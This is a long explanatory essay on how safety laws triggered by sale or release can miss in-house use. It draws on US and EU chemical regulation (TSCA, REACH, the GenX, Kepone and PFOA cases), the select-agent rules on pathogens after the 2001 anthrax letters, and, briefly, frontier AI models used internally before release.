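# When rules triggered by sale or release miss in-house use: chemicals, biotechnology, finance, defence research and frontier AI

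## What is a deployment trigger, and what can fall outside it?

Many safety laws apply only when a particular event, such as sale, shipment or public release, happens or is about to happen. This legal condition is called a deployment trigger. For example, a toy maker must establish that a toy is safe before selling it, but needs no safety file for a toy that is never sold. The paperwork is often due shortly before the event, but it is required only because the event is going to happen.

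In-house use is the use of a technology only by the organisation that made it. A factory may clean its vessels with a solvent it invented, and a hospital laboratory may design a blood test and run it only on the samples it receives. A rule with a deployment trigger may never apply to in-house use, however long the use lasts and however dangerous the technology is. A toxic vapour does the same damage to the lungs whether or not the liquid has been sold. Lawmakers have faced this mismatch in chemicals, biotechnology, medical testing, finance and weapons research, and they now face it in artificial intelligence.

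The usual trigger in European Union law is called "placing on the market". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) explain the term as the first making available of a product on the Union market. They apply it to each unit separately, so ten identical ladders are each placed on the market individually. A ladder that the manufacturer builds for its own warehouse is normally never placed on the market. The law firm Cooley (2022) reported that the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, still contains the long-standing guidance that a product made for own use does not count as placed on the market, but that new guidance in the same edition appeared to conflict with this.

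### Why lawmakers choose sale or release

The simplest reason is that outsiders can see a sale. National authorities in the EU check products on the market and alert the other member states to dangerous ones through a shared system called Safety Gate. An official can start checking by walking into a shop, but would need a right of entry and some reason to use it to find a substance that never leaves a factory.

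Rule-makers often cannot write down exactly what they want to prevent, so they regulate an easily checked stand-in, or proxy, as LawAI, a legal research institute, explains in an article on what it calls the governance misspecification problem. The article borrows an example from the philosopher Frederick Schauer: a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely above 55 and others dangerously below it. Sale is a similar proxy for the moment when a product may hurt someone.

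The proxy works well for consumer goods, because sale is also the point at which strangers become exposed. Customers have to rely on the label, whereas the maker's own staff work for an employer who knows what the product contains and usually has separate duties to them under workplace safety law. The Commission describes protecting consumers from dangerous products as a main purpose of the EU's general safety rules, and a market trigger follows from that purpose. The proxy works less well for things that can leave a site without being sold, such as fumes, waste water and living organisms.

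A sale trigger also exempts research. Chemists make many compounds that are never used outside the laboratory. A full safety file on each would be expensive and give an agency little information, since nobody yet knows what the compound is for, how much of it anyone will make or who will handle it.

In the United States there was also a constitutional reason. Congress regulates business largely through its power over interstate commerce, and a series of older court decisions treated production, manufacturing and mining as local matters outside that power. A statute governing what a manufacturer did with its own output was therefore more open to challenge than one that applied to goods as they crossed state lines.

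The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) removed most of that difficulty. Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had a federal allotment of 11.1 acres of wheat for his 1941 crop. He sowed 23 acres, harvested 239 bushels from the excess and faced a penalty of $117.11. He usually fed part of his wheat to his animals and ground some into flour for the household, and he argued that Congress could not regulate growing and consuming wheat on a farm. Congress had written the statute to cover such farmers, defining "market" to include feeding wheat to livestock if the farmer sold the animals or their products. The government's lawyers, wary of the older decisions, argued first that the statute regulated only marketing. The Court held that Congress's power did not depend on whether the activity was called marketing. Congress could regulate even a local, non-commercial activity "if it exerts a substantial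 economic effect on interstate commerce", and home-grown wheat had such an effect because a farmer who grows his own does not buy it, and there are many farmers.

The same reasoning fits a chemical firm that makes its own solvent instead of buying one. According to Teaching American History's *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Court struck down no major federal law on commerce grounds from that 1942 decision until 1995. So when Congress has written a sale trigger into a safety statute since 1942, it has generally done so by choice or by copying an older law's wording, and seldom because it had no alternative. The statute in *Wickard* also defined "market" to cover grain that never left the farm, so a reader who didn't check the definition would have got the law wrong.

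### Five ways in-house use can escape

Suppose a firm invents a compound, makes a few tonnes of it a year to clean vessels in its own plant, and never sells any. Whether the firm must notify a regulator depends on the wording of the law.

The duty may begin only at sale or transfer: *no person may sell or ship a new chemical without first notifying the agency*. The regulator then never hears about the cleaning compound, and the firm has broken no rule. One American chemical regulation in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations) defines manufacture for commercial purposes to include making any amount of a substance "for use by the manufacturer". The fee rules for new-chemical notices, also in the eCFR, define a "final product" to include a new substance that a person makes for its own use, unless it is an intermediate, meaning a substance that the maker consumes in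 producing another. A duty to notify based on either definition would cover the cleaning compound.

A research exemption frees research, development or testing from duties that apply to commercial activity, as in *every maker of a new chemical must notify the agency, except for research and development*. American chemical law has one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024), a firm may make a new substance without the usual notice if it makes only small quantities solely for research and development, tells the people who work with the substance about any risks it has identified, and has a technically qualified person use the substance or directly supervise its use. An exempt compound is therefore still subject to some rules, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) need not know that it exists. EPA's *Research and Development Exemption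 for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, a guidance page on the Toxic Substances Control Act, states that firms need no application and quotes the statute's wording, which extends to research "for the development of a product".

The law therefore lets the firm's chemists test the compound in flasks without notifying the agency. Once the plant uses it by the tonne, the use is no longer in "small quantities" or "solely" for testing, and the firm must file a notice. The rule is harder to apply in between, when a trial run in a production vessel both tests the compound and cleans the vessel. The firm itself decides when the trials have ended. If it decides wrongly, the agency has received no application and so has no record that would prompt it to ask.

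A rule may bind only recipients of public money. For example, it may require any institution that accepts a research grant to report the new compounds it makes. A firm that paid for its own research would not have to report a compound, even though a university that made the same compound on a grant would. Governments like such conditions because a funding body can often write them into the terms of a grant without a new statute. The usual sanction is loss of the grant, which does not threaten a firm that never took one. If the firm later accepts a grant for an unrelated project, whether it must report the compound depends on whether the condition applies to the project or to the whole institution.

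The actor may be exempt, either as a government body or as a certain kind of private firm. If the rule read *every manufacturer except a federal facility must notify*, our firm would have to tell the regulator about the compound, but an army plant doing the same thing would not. If the rule exempted businesses that were already operating when the law took effect, our firm would have to notify only if it had started later. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a study of how American law lifts obligations, describes a government case. The Secretary of Homeland Security waived more than two dozen laws to build sections of wall on the Mexican border, including laws that would normally have required environmental reviews. Some sections then made water run-off worse in the desert's monsoon season, and officials had to leave gates in the wall open.

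Finally, an agency may have the power to require notification but choose not to use it. Suppose the statute requires every manufacturer to notify, without exception, but the agency has announced that for now it will not enforce this against firms whose compounds stay on site. This is enforcement discretion, an agency's choice not to apply a rule it believes it has the power to apply. The agency then learns of a compound only if the firm volunteers the information, a gap that does not appear in the statute's text. The agency can reverse its policy without new legislation, though by then other firms may have built plants in reliance on it. As Coglianese and colleagues show, American administrative law generally puts fewer procedural demands on an agency when it relieves people of obligations than when it imposes them, and courts review such relief less closely.

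One law can contain several of these features. If a legislature drops the word "sell" from a statute but keeps a wide research exemption, the change may lead very few additional firms to report.

### Gaps and deliberate exemptions

An omission from a rule can be an unintended gap or a deliberate exemption. People tend to call both loopholes, which hides a difference that matters when deciding what to do next.

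A rule is underinclusive when it fails to cover conduct that its own purpose calls for it to cover. LawAI gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress required makers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties. Congress assumed that households would soon own digital tape recorders, and it defined the recordings to leave out anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, which meant hard drives. Households bought computers and MP3 players instead. The Act had been in force for less than six years when the record industry sued the maker of an early player called the Rio. A federal appeals court held that the device fell outside the Act because it copied music from a hard drive, and accepted that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act". People with a motive will look for such gaps. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty barred its parties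 from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that travelled along an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, and it did not agree to a ban on such missiles until 1979.

Deliberate exemptions are common. Coglianese and colleagues used a computer to analyse federal statutes and regulations and found roughly one word that relieves people of an obligation for every five or six that impose one, a ratio they regard as conservative. They distinguish carveouts, which lawmakers write into a rule for a whole category, from dispensations, which officials grant afterwards case by case. Both can be sensible, since they spare firms pointless expense and let an agency focus its staff on larger risks. But they can also cancel a rule's benefits or reward the well connected. In 1973 the EPA exempted ships from its permit rules for water pollution because, an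 agency official later explained, "we thought that was not an important area to deal with". Ships went on discharging ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades and brought in zebra mussels, which clog municipal pipes and cause millions of dollars of damage a year.

A critic of an unintended gap need only show that the omitted activity falls within the law's purpose and that better wording would cover it without undue burden. A critic of a deliberate exemption has more to prove, because somebody weighed the matter, or at least had the job of weighing it. The critic must show that the reasons for the exemption were bad or no longer apply. Evidence of harm is not enough, because a legislature that exempts research accepts that some laboratory accidents will happen outside the regulator's oversight, and it may be right to accept this.

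Real omissions are not always clearly deliberate or accidental. Congress left hard drives out of the recording Act on purpose but did not foresee what would follow. The EPA also exempted ships on purpose, but the official's explanation suggests that the agency gave the matter little thought. The text of a rule therefore cannot settle whether an omission was deliberate, and one has to look at hearings, agency statements and the state of the technology at the time. If a sale trigger leaves out the hypothetical cleaning compound, the legislature may have decided that workplace law was enough for chemicals that stay inside a plant, or it may have been thinking only of chemicals sold in shops. A research exemption or an announced enforcement policy is nearly always deliberate at the start, but it may later cover more activity than anyone intended.

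### The same question for frontier AI models

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and its developer often uses it before anyone else can buy access. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and finds signs in company documents that staff also used GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before their release. This is called internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. It may be temporary or last for the model's whole life. Like the firm with the cleaning compound, the developer is using its own product without having sold it, and that use may include helping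 to build the model's successor. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that recent AI rules inherited from product regulation the assumption that duties begin at market entry, and that such assumptions leave three gaps, in the rules' scope, in the timing of assessments and in what regulators can find out. As with chemicals, what a rule covers depends on how its trigger is worded. The EU's AI Act can be triggered by "putting into service" as well as by placing on the market. Putting into service includes supplying an AI system for the provider's own use, but Pistillo still regards it as an open question how far the Act applies to internal deployment.

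## Did chemical law miss what manufacturers made and used themselves?

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the main American law on industrial chemicals, a firm's central duty is to notify EPA at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical for commercial purposes, even if it will never sell any. The U.S. Code defines "manufacture" as importing, producing or manufacturing, with no mention of sale. A chemical is "new" if it is missing from EPA's list of chemicals, the Inventory. The firm with the cleaning compound would therefore have to file a notice before its first production run.

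This design answered a complaint about older laws. According to Yen and Bowers's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2021), a summary for Congress, White House advisers had found that the government could act only at the end of a chemical's life or on particular uses, such as pesticides and food. Congress also declared in the Act that it could not regulate interstate trade in chemicals effectively without regulating trade within each state, which is close to the reasoning in *Wickard*. According to United States and West Virginia's *Complaint* (2026), from a pollution case discussed below, a firm's notice must state the sites it controls where it will make, process or use the chemical, how many workers will be exposed and for how long, and what will escape into the environment.

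One part of the Act does depend on distribution. To "process" a chemical means to prepare it for distribution in commerce, so a firm that buys a listed chemical and prepares it only for its own use is not a processor. EPA can designate a "significant new use" of a chemical and require notice before that use begins, but only manufacturers and processors have to give notice.

For forty years, until Congress amended the Act in 2016, EPA also did not have to reach a finding on each new chemical it was notified about. A firm could start production when the review period ran out unless the agency had acted. EPA must now make a determination before production can start. In the 2024 rule that wrote this change into its regulations, reproduced in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Petition for Review* (2025), EPA described its task as judging chemicals before they "proceed to the marketplace", which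 may help explain why people think the trigger is sale.

### What still escaped the notice

Chemicals already in commerce when the Act took effect went onto the Inventory, and their makers did not have to file anything. EPA could still restrict them, but it first had to show an unreasonable risk, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out parts of its asbestos rule after holding that the agency had to weigh the costs. Yen and Bowers count few restrictions on these older chemicals, including limits on PCBs, on some uses of asbestos and on chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol cans. These chemicals escaped review because of their age, even if they were widely sold, so this gap had nothing to do with in-house use.

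Research quantities were also exempt, and this exemption benefits in-house work most. It covers only "small quantities", but the rules set no figure. EPA explained in the Federal Register (1986) that the phrase means no more than the research needs, because no single limit would suit the variety of work in the industry. Everyone who commented on the point agreed. A production trial can therefore qualify even if it needs several tonnes, and a flask may be too much if the experiment needs less.

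The maker assesses the risk itself instead of notifying EPA. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must review the information it already has: reports of harm to people exposed to the substance, warnings from suppliers, health and environmental data, and any health information attached to EPA rules that it knows about. It is also responsible for the adequacy of any warning it gives to people who handle the substance. It does not have to run new tests, so these people may get no warning about a substance that nobody has studied. Work done entirely in a laboratory does not need this review if the staff follow prudent practice for chemicals of unknown toxicity. EPA puts the burden on the maker to prove that an activity is exempt.

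The research exemption extends beyond in-house use. A firm may sell an experimental chemical to other researchers, or sell finished articles that contain one. In an example EPA gave in 1986, a car painted with an experimental pigment could go on sale without a notice, but a can of the same paint could not. The firm may also burn leftover research material as fuel or turn it into other chemicals.

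Low-volume chemicals get a shorter review under their own exemption. The firm tells EPA what the chemical is, what it is for and where it will be made 30 days before production, instead of 90. EPA set the limit at 1,000 kilograms a year in 1985 and raised it to 10,000 in 1995. If the firm does not have figures on worker exposure or releases readily available, it need not supply them, and EPA generally assumes high exposure. EPA may grant the exemption only if the chemical "will not present an unreasonable risk", and can later withdraw the exemption.

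The remaining category is byproducts, which the regulations define as chemicals produced "without a separate commercial intent" while a firm is making, using or disposing of something else. A firm that treats a byproduct as waste generally files no notice for it. Intermediates that never leave the reaction equipment are also exempt. This makes some sense, since most chemical processes generate dozens of minor substances and a separate file on each would overwhelm the agency. But the byproduct exemption depends on why a substance is produced, which has no bearing on how toxic it is.

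### GenX: one molecule, two legal positions

The clearest example comes from the Fayetteville Works, a chemical plant on the Cape Fear River in North Carolina. It makes per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a family of synthetic compounds whose carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that many of the compounds hardly break down in nature. DuPont ran the plant until 2015, when it spun off this part of its business as Chemours.

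In June 2008 DuPont notified EPA of two new substances, an acid and its ammonium salt, both now commonly called GenX. It wanted them to replace PFOA, an older PFAS used as a processing aid in making fluorinated plastics. The notice worked much as Congress had intended. EPA concluded that the substances would persist in the environment and might be toxic and build up in people and animals, and in 2009 it agreed a binding order with the company.

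EPA's *Consent Order and Determinations Supporting Consent Order* also shows what a second review can add. The scientists who ran a 28-day study in rats concluded that males could take 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day without harm, attributing the changes they saw to normal variation and adaptation. EPA's reviewer looked at the same results, noted enlarged livers and falls in red blood cells at lower doses, and set the harmless dose at 0.3 milligrams per kilogram a day.

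The order required DuPont to capture, destroy or recycle 99 per cent of the two substances from its waste water and air emissions. Workers had to wear protective equipment, and the company could not exceed set production volumes until it had submitted further toxicity studies. These requirements applied inside the plant, whether or not DuPont sold any GenX. But the order exempted the two substances when they were made in research quantities or arose only as byproducts.

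At Fayetteville, GenX did arise as a byproduct. According to the John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank, the plant had been releasing it into the river this way since as far back as 1980, almost thirty years before DuPont made it commercially. North Carolina DEQ (2019), the state's environment department, describes two production areas on the site, one making the GenX processing aid and another making other fluorinated chemicals, including vinyl ethers. The byproduct came from the vinyl ether process. So the 99 per cent rule covered GenX from one part of the site and not from another, although both discharged into the same river, which people drank from.

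Outsiders found the contamination by testing the water. In 2016, Mei Sun, Detlef Knappe and colleagues published measurements from a treatment works downstream of the plant. The untreated river water contained an average of 631 nanograms of GenX per litre across 37 samples, and treatment removed almost none of it. EPA had set no health advisory level for GenX at the time, but its level for PFOA and a related compound was 70 nanograms per litre. The Wilmington *StarNews* reported the findings in the summer of 2017. About 300,000 people drank the water, according to the *North Carolina GenX and other PFAS Timeline* (2021) by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented an environmental group in the later litigation.

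WRAL's *Judge approves deal between state, Chemours to police GenX emissions* reports that the coverage prompted a state investigation, and that Chemours says it stopped releasing GenX in its waste water that summer. North Carolina sued in September 2017. GenX levels in the river kept spiking because the chemical was also coming from the plant's chimneys and from soil it had already contaminated. A February 2019 court order, set out in North Carolina DEQ's *Chemours Consent Order*, required Chemours to test private wells, provide replacement drinking water and cut its discharges.

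The byproduct exemption was only partly to blame. The Clean Water Act forbids the discharge of any pollutant into a river without a permit, whatever the firm's reason for making it, and the state's lawsuit accused Chemours of discharging PFAS that it had not disclosed when it applied for its permit. So a law with no market trigger already covered the byproduct, but officials did not know it was there. The TSCA exemption contributed by removing an occasion on which the company would have had to describe the byproduct to a regulator.

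In February 2019 EPA issued notices alleging that Chemours had violated the 2009 order on the commercial product by failing to control waste water and emissions from its use of GenX, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *EPA Citation to Chemours Shows Enforcement Push Under TSCA*. The allegations followed inspections in 2017, eight years after the order and after the newspaper reports. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Investigation At US EPA Probes Oversight Of GenX Manufacture* reports that EPA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, opened an inquiry into what EPA had done to check compliance.

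The federal case reached a proposed settlement in June 2026. The case covers plants in three states and alleged breaches of water, waste and chemical law. EPA's *Chemours Settlement Summary* (2026) lists three violations of TSCA: leaving relevant information out of the notice, failing to keep records that the order required, and making and processing PFAS outside an enclosed process. The last of these rests partly on a 1987 rule on a GenX ingredient, which requires notice before any new use other than as an intermediate in an enclosed process. That requirement depends on how the firm handles the chemical, whether or not the firm sells it. Chemours agreed to pay a penalty of $22.5 million, set according to its ability to pay, and the penalty and clean-up measures together should cost more than $450 million. The settlement still needed a court's approval when the agencies announced it, and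 EPA (2026) noted that Chemours may continue making PFAS for critical commercial and military uses.

### Kepone: a registered product and an unsafe plant

People arguing about market-based rules often cite an older disaster, the poisoning of workers who made the insecticide Kepone in Hopewell, Virginia. The American firm Allied Chemical had developed Kepone, and in March 1974 Life Science Products, a small company that two former Allied employees had set up, began making it for Allied. Workers handled the powder with little protection and soon developed tremors, which they called the Kepone shakes, along with weight loss and chest pain. In July 1975 a local doctor sent a patient's blood to the federal Center for Disease Control, which found a high level of Kepone. The state's epidemiologist visited the plant and found more sick workers, and the plant closed that month. Investigators later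 identified Kepone poisoning in 76 of the 133 current and former workers they examined.

Allied had registered Kepone under American pesticide law, which required registration before a firm could distribute or sell a pesticide within the United States. Registration covered what the product contained, what its label said, and whether customers could use it as directed without unreasonable harm. Most Kepone went abroad, and exports were largely exempt. Amendments in 1972 required pesticide factories to register and report how much they produced. Neither duty made anyone check how much dust the workers breathed or what went down the drain, so the regulator could have held a complete file on Kepone without learning about either problem at Hopewell.

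Kepone is therefore a poor example of in-house use in the strict sense. Life Science sold what it made to Allied, which met the deployment trigger, and the people Kepone hurt were exposed before the sale. Other laws did apply to the plant. A former employee complained to the federal workplace safety agency in 1974, but the agency did not inspect. Kepone waste disrupted the city's sewage works and flowed into the James River, which Virginia closed to fishing in December 1975. A federal judge fined Allied $13.24 million for water pollution in 1976, then cut the fine to about $5 million after the company paid $8 million into a new environmental fund.

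Congress passed TSCA fifteen months after the plant closed. The act excluded pesticides on the ground that another law already covered them, so even the new duty to notify before manufacture would not have applied to Kepone. The boundary between the two laws still complicates research. EPA conceded in 1986 that it is hard to say when an experimental chemical becomes a pesticide, since its maker may not yet know what it will do. The agency exempted research aimed exclusively at pesticides from its TSCA research conditions, even before the developer applies for an experimental permit.

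### PFOA: a duty to report what only the firm knew

Section 8(e) of TSCA also applies to both old and new chemicals. It requires a firm that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty applies equally to risks inside a plant and risks to customers, and on paper it covers much of what the exemptions leave out.

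DuPont had used PFOA at its Washington Works in West Virginia since the 1950s, so the chemical was on the Inventory and needed no notice. In 1981 the company tested the blood of pregnant employees and found that PFOA had passed from at least one of them to her baby. Within a few years it also found the chemical in public drinking water near the plant. EPA alleged in 2004 that DuPont had reported neither finding when it should have. The agency had learned of them largely from documents that surfaced when the plant's neighbours sued. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting that it had broken the law. The settlement included $6.25 million for environmental projects and a $10.25 million penalty, which EPA called the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained.

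Section 8(e) was worded broadly enough to cover in-house use. Its weakness is that the firm decides whether a finding amounts to a substantial risk, and nobody outside knows there was a decision to make. The GenX rat study shows that two readers can interpret the same data very differently. By contrast, a notice before manufacture is due at a known time, and the firm must include the health data it holds, whether or not it thinks they are alarming. The firm can still leave something out, as the government now alleges of the 2008 notice, but the agency has a document to compare with what emerges later.

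Penalties can make withholding information more expensive, though in this case the payment came 24 years after the blood tests. EPA was still asking similar questions in 2019. *EPA hits chemical maker for not notifying on new compounds* (Dalesio, 2019) reported the agency's finding that Chemours had failed to show when it learned that GenX had contaminated wells near its plants.

### How the European rules compare

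The EU adopted its main chemicals law, REACH, in 2006. Like TSCA, it covers production as well as sale. A firm must register a substance before making or importing a tonne or more of it a year. If the firm made a few tonnes of the cleaning compound a year, it would have to register the compound and submit data on its hazards, even though it would never sell it.

REACH relaxes these duties for intermediates according to how well the firm contains them. It does not apply to a substance that stays inside the reaction equipment. If the firm takes the substance out and stores it on the same site, it needs only a reduced registration, mainly of information it already has, provided that it keeps the substance rigorously contained from production to disposal. If the substance travels to another site under the same controls, the firm must add basic test data once the volume reaches 1,000 tonnes a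 year. The cleaning compound would not qualify for these relaxed rules, because the firm uses it as a solvent and does not turn it into another substance.

The larger difference from American law is in research. A European firm can use a substance to develop a product or process for five years without registering it, in any quantity the work needs, but it must notify the European Chemicals Agency of the substance's identity, the expected quantity and any customers taking part. The agency can then impose conditions, such as limiting the substance to trained staff or requiring the firm to collect what remains for disposal. EPA would not know about an equivalent American trial.

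REACH allows a longer research exemption for substances kept in-house. The European agency can ordinarily extend the initial five years by up to five more, but by up to ten if the substance is not placed on the market. A firm that keeps an experimental chemical to itself can therefore go up to fifteen years without registering it, if its research programme justifies the time. The agency still knows about the substance during those years, which makes the exemption easier to defend than one that firms need not report.

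The EU has not closed the gap that GenX exposed. REACH exempts byproducts from registration unless someone imports them or places them on the market in their own right. If a European plant discharged an unwanted PFAS in its waste water, the discharge would be a matter for pollution permits, as it was in North Carolina.

### PFAS exemptions in 2025 and 2026

American rules on PFAS have tightened in one area. *Petition to the United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Madiraju, Gartner and Joglekar, 2022), filed on behalf of sixteen environmental and community groups, reports that by October 2022 EPA had approved about 600 PFAS through the low-volume exemption and a companion exemption for chemicals with low release and exposure. The petition argues that PFAS are harmful in such small amounts that EPA could not lawfully find that these chemicals "will not present an unreasonable risk".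 Weight is a weak proxy for danger here. If a company made the low-volume exemption's yearly limit of 10,000 kilograms entirely as GenX, and all of it reached fresh water, it would be enough to bring about 16 cubic kilometres of water to the average concentration that Sun and colleagues measured in the Cape Fear River.

EPA's rule of December 2024, in force since 17 January 2025, made PFAS ineligible for both exemptions, so a new PFAS now needs a full notice however little of it a firm makes. Under the rule, applicants for either exemption can also no longer begin production when the 30 days run out without a decision. In January 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups behind the 2022 petition, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Premanufacture Notification Exemptions* still contained the bar on PFAS in June 2026.

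The bar applies to new applications and does not by itself cancel approvals already granted. EPA may withdraw an approval at any time if the chemical no longer meets the conditions, but only through a separate procedure. In 1985 it described this power as the most important safeguard in the scheme. A 2021 petition had also asked EPA to stop PFAS makers from using the exemption for byproducts, but the 2024 rule did not take up that request, and it left the research exemption unchanged. A firm that wants to make fifty kilograms of a new PFAS for its own production line must now submit it for full review, while a firm whose process creates the same compound as unwanted waste need not file a notice.

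## Why did biology rules follow shipments and public money rather than possession?

American chemical law generally requires a notice before a firm makes a new substance. Federal rules on dangerous microbes, by contrast, for years applied when a laboratory sent a listed microbe to another laboratory or accepted federal research money. A laboratory that already held anthrax, sent none out and paid for its own work had no duty to register with a federal regulator. Congress closed this gap in 2002 for a list of the most dangerous microbes. For much other laboratory work, the main federal biosafety rules still depend on the source of funding.

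### A mail order for plague

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacist groups, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes in Maryland. He used the letterhead of a laboratory he had made up. The supplier sent the vials but became suspicious when Harris phoned to complain about the delay, and the police found them in his car. Federal law made it a crime to possess plague bacteria only if the owner meant to use them as a weapon, so prosecutors charged Harris with fraud over the order, and he received probation.

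Congress responded in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996, which told the health department to regulate transfers of select agents, meaning pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. The department's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote the rule, which from April 1997 required a laboratory to register before sending or receiving any agent on a list that had 42 entries by 2002. The sender and recipient both had to fill in a form naming the agent, the amount and the intended use. The sender also had to check that the recipient was registered, which would have stopped someone like Harris.

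Several commenters on the draft asked whether the rule also governed possession, and CDC replied in *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996) that it did not. A culture already in a laboratory's freezer required no action until someone transferred it. A registered laboratory could also move an agent between rooms on one site without the form, as long as the use stayed the same and the laboratory kept its own records.

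The rule covered shipments rather than possession largely because the statute referred to transfers. CDC also wanted to protect the public "without encumbering legitimate scientific and medical research" and to avoid building a large new federal bureaucracy. It had studied tougher models, including the licences that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires for radioactive materials, and borrowed only parts of them, so it exempted possession deliberately. But Congress had also asked for safeguards to keep these agents from terrorists, and a rule about transfers does little to stop someone who already has access to the agents at work. A few commenters warned that the rule would not protect against terrorism.

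### What the government knew in the autumn of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. On 6 November, Senator Dianne Feinstein asked James Caruso, a senior FBI official, how many US laboratories handled anthrax. "We do not know that at this time," he answered, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Germs, Toxins and Terror* (2002). He also could not say how many could make anthrax of the quality found in the letters. Feinstein blamed the law, which did not require laboratories to register what they held.

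In *Re: 300 labs?!* (2004), a private email to the biologist Matthew Meselson, an FBI staff member recalled having a better answer ready: 96 laboratories held disease-causing anthrax under the transfer rules, and at least 25,000 more were exempt and might possibly have had some. The writer doubted that anywhere near 25,000 did. This is one person's memory of a hearing two and a half years earlier, but it fits how the rule worked. The government could count registered laboratories but had little idea what the others held. Clinical laboratories that used the agents only for diagnosis and similar purposes were exempt even from the transfer rule, and some people had told CDC in 1996 that its related exemption for patients' samples was a loophole.

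Investigators therefore had to build their own list of holders, as the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes. The spores were of the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated only once in nature, from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. CDC supplied its list of laboratories registered to work with anthrax, but could not guarantee that it was complete. The investigators went through CDC's records of every anthrax transfer from 1997 to 2001, subpoenaed inventories from more than 100 high-containment laboratories, interviewed scientists and searched the published literature for mentions of the strain. They found 15 laboratories in the United States and three abroad that held it. The forms required by the transfer rule helped them trace the strain, but it had been in laboratories for sixteen years before those forms existed.

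In 2010 the department closed the case and named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, as the sole culprit. Genetic tests had led investigators to RMR-1029, a flask of spores he had made and looked after. Records showed him alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not give a good reason. The department also cited his emails, his expertise and his attempts to cast suspicion on colleagues. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court tested the evidence.

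The FBI had asked the National Research Council, part of the US national academies, to review the science. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) accepted that the spores were of the Ames strain, but concluded that the science alone could not settle where they came from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask but did not prove it. Some of the shared mutations could have arisen separately in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not explored rigorously. The comparison samples were also imperfect, because the subpoenas did not tell laboratories precisely enough how to prepare them. The Department of Justice had inferred that the culprit must have had significant technical skill, but the review found no scientific basis for estimating the skill or time required. The committee did not review the detective work and took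 no position on Ivins's guilt. The official attribution therefore depends heavily on the circumstantial evidence against him.

If the FBI is right that Ivins carried out the attack, the gap in the 1996 rule probably did not make it possible. Ivins had sent small amounts from the flask to two other American laboratories after October 1997, so the Army institute was already making transfers that the rule regulated. A register of every holder would have included the institute, but Ivins would still have had access to the spores. The lack of a register slowed the search for suspects, although the case took years mainly because scientists had to invent the genetic tests. If the FBI is wrong, the spores may have come from somewhere else, and a full list of holders would have mattered more.

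### The extension to possession and use

Congress passed an antiterrorism law in October 2001, before investigators knew who had sent the anthrax letters. The law made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose could not reasonably justify. It also barred certain people, including those convicted of a felony, from possessing select agents.

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act followed in June 2002. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2002), a review by Congress's audit office, the act required every facility that possessed select agents to register, whether or not it sent or received any. It also required a national database that described the agents in enough detail to tell strains apart, so that officials could trace the source after an attack. Investigators had been trying to piece this information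 together from subpoenas.

CDC staff told GAO that extending the rules from transfer to possession might increase their responsibilities tenfold, because many more facilities held the agents than had registered to transfer them. The programme had nine staff in the 2001 financial year and authority for 21 in the next. Even under the narrower rules, GAO found significant weaknesses in how the programme inspected facilities and monitored transfers.

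The rules CDC issued in December 2002 cover possession, use and transfer, and their main elements remain in place. A laboratory must register before it acquires an agent and name an official responsible for compliance. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against a list of disqualifying facts, such as a felony conviction. The laboratory must have written plans for safety, security and emergencies, provide regular training, keep an inventory, and report any theft, loss or release. Inspectors may visit. Some experiments need approval in advance, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. A clinical laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample remains exempt if it reports the finding and promptly destroys the agent or transfers it to a registered facility.

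New rules issued in 2012 require facilities that hold the agents with the greatest risk of misuse, including anthrax, to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access and to keep monitoring them afterwards. The anthrax case was one reason for the change. Investigators who read Ivins's emails concluded that he had serious psychological problems at the time of the attacks, which a register of laboratories would not have revealed.

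The Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which CDC runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture, carried out 196 inspections and denied 18 people access in 2024. These figures show that the rules are in use, but not how many accidents or thefts they prevented. Registered laboratories still make mistakes. In 2014, a CDC laboratory passed on anthrax that its staff wrongly believed they had killed, possibly exposing dozens of colleagues.

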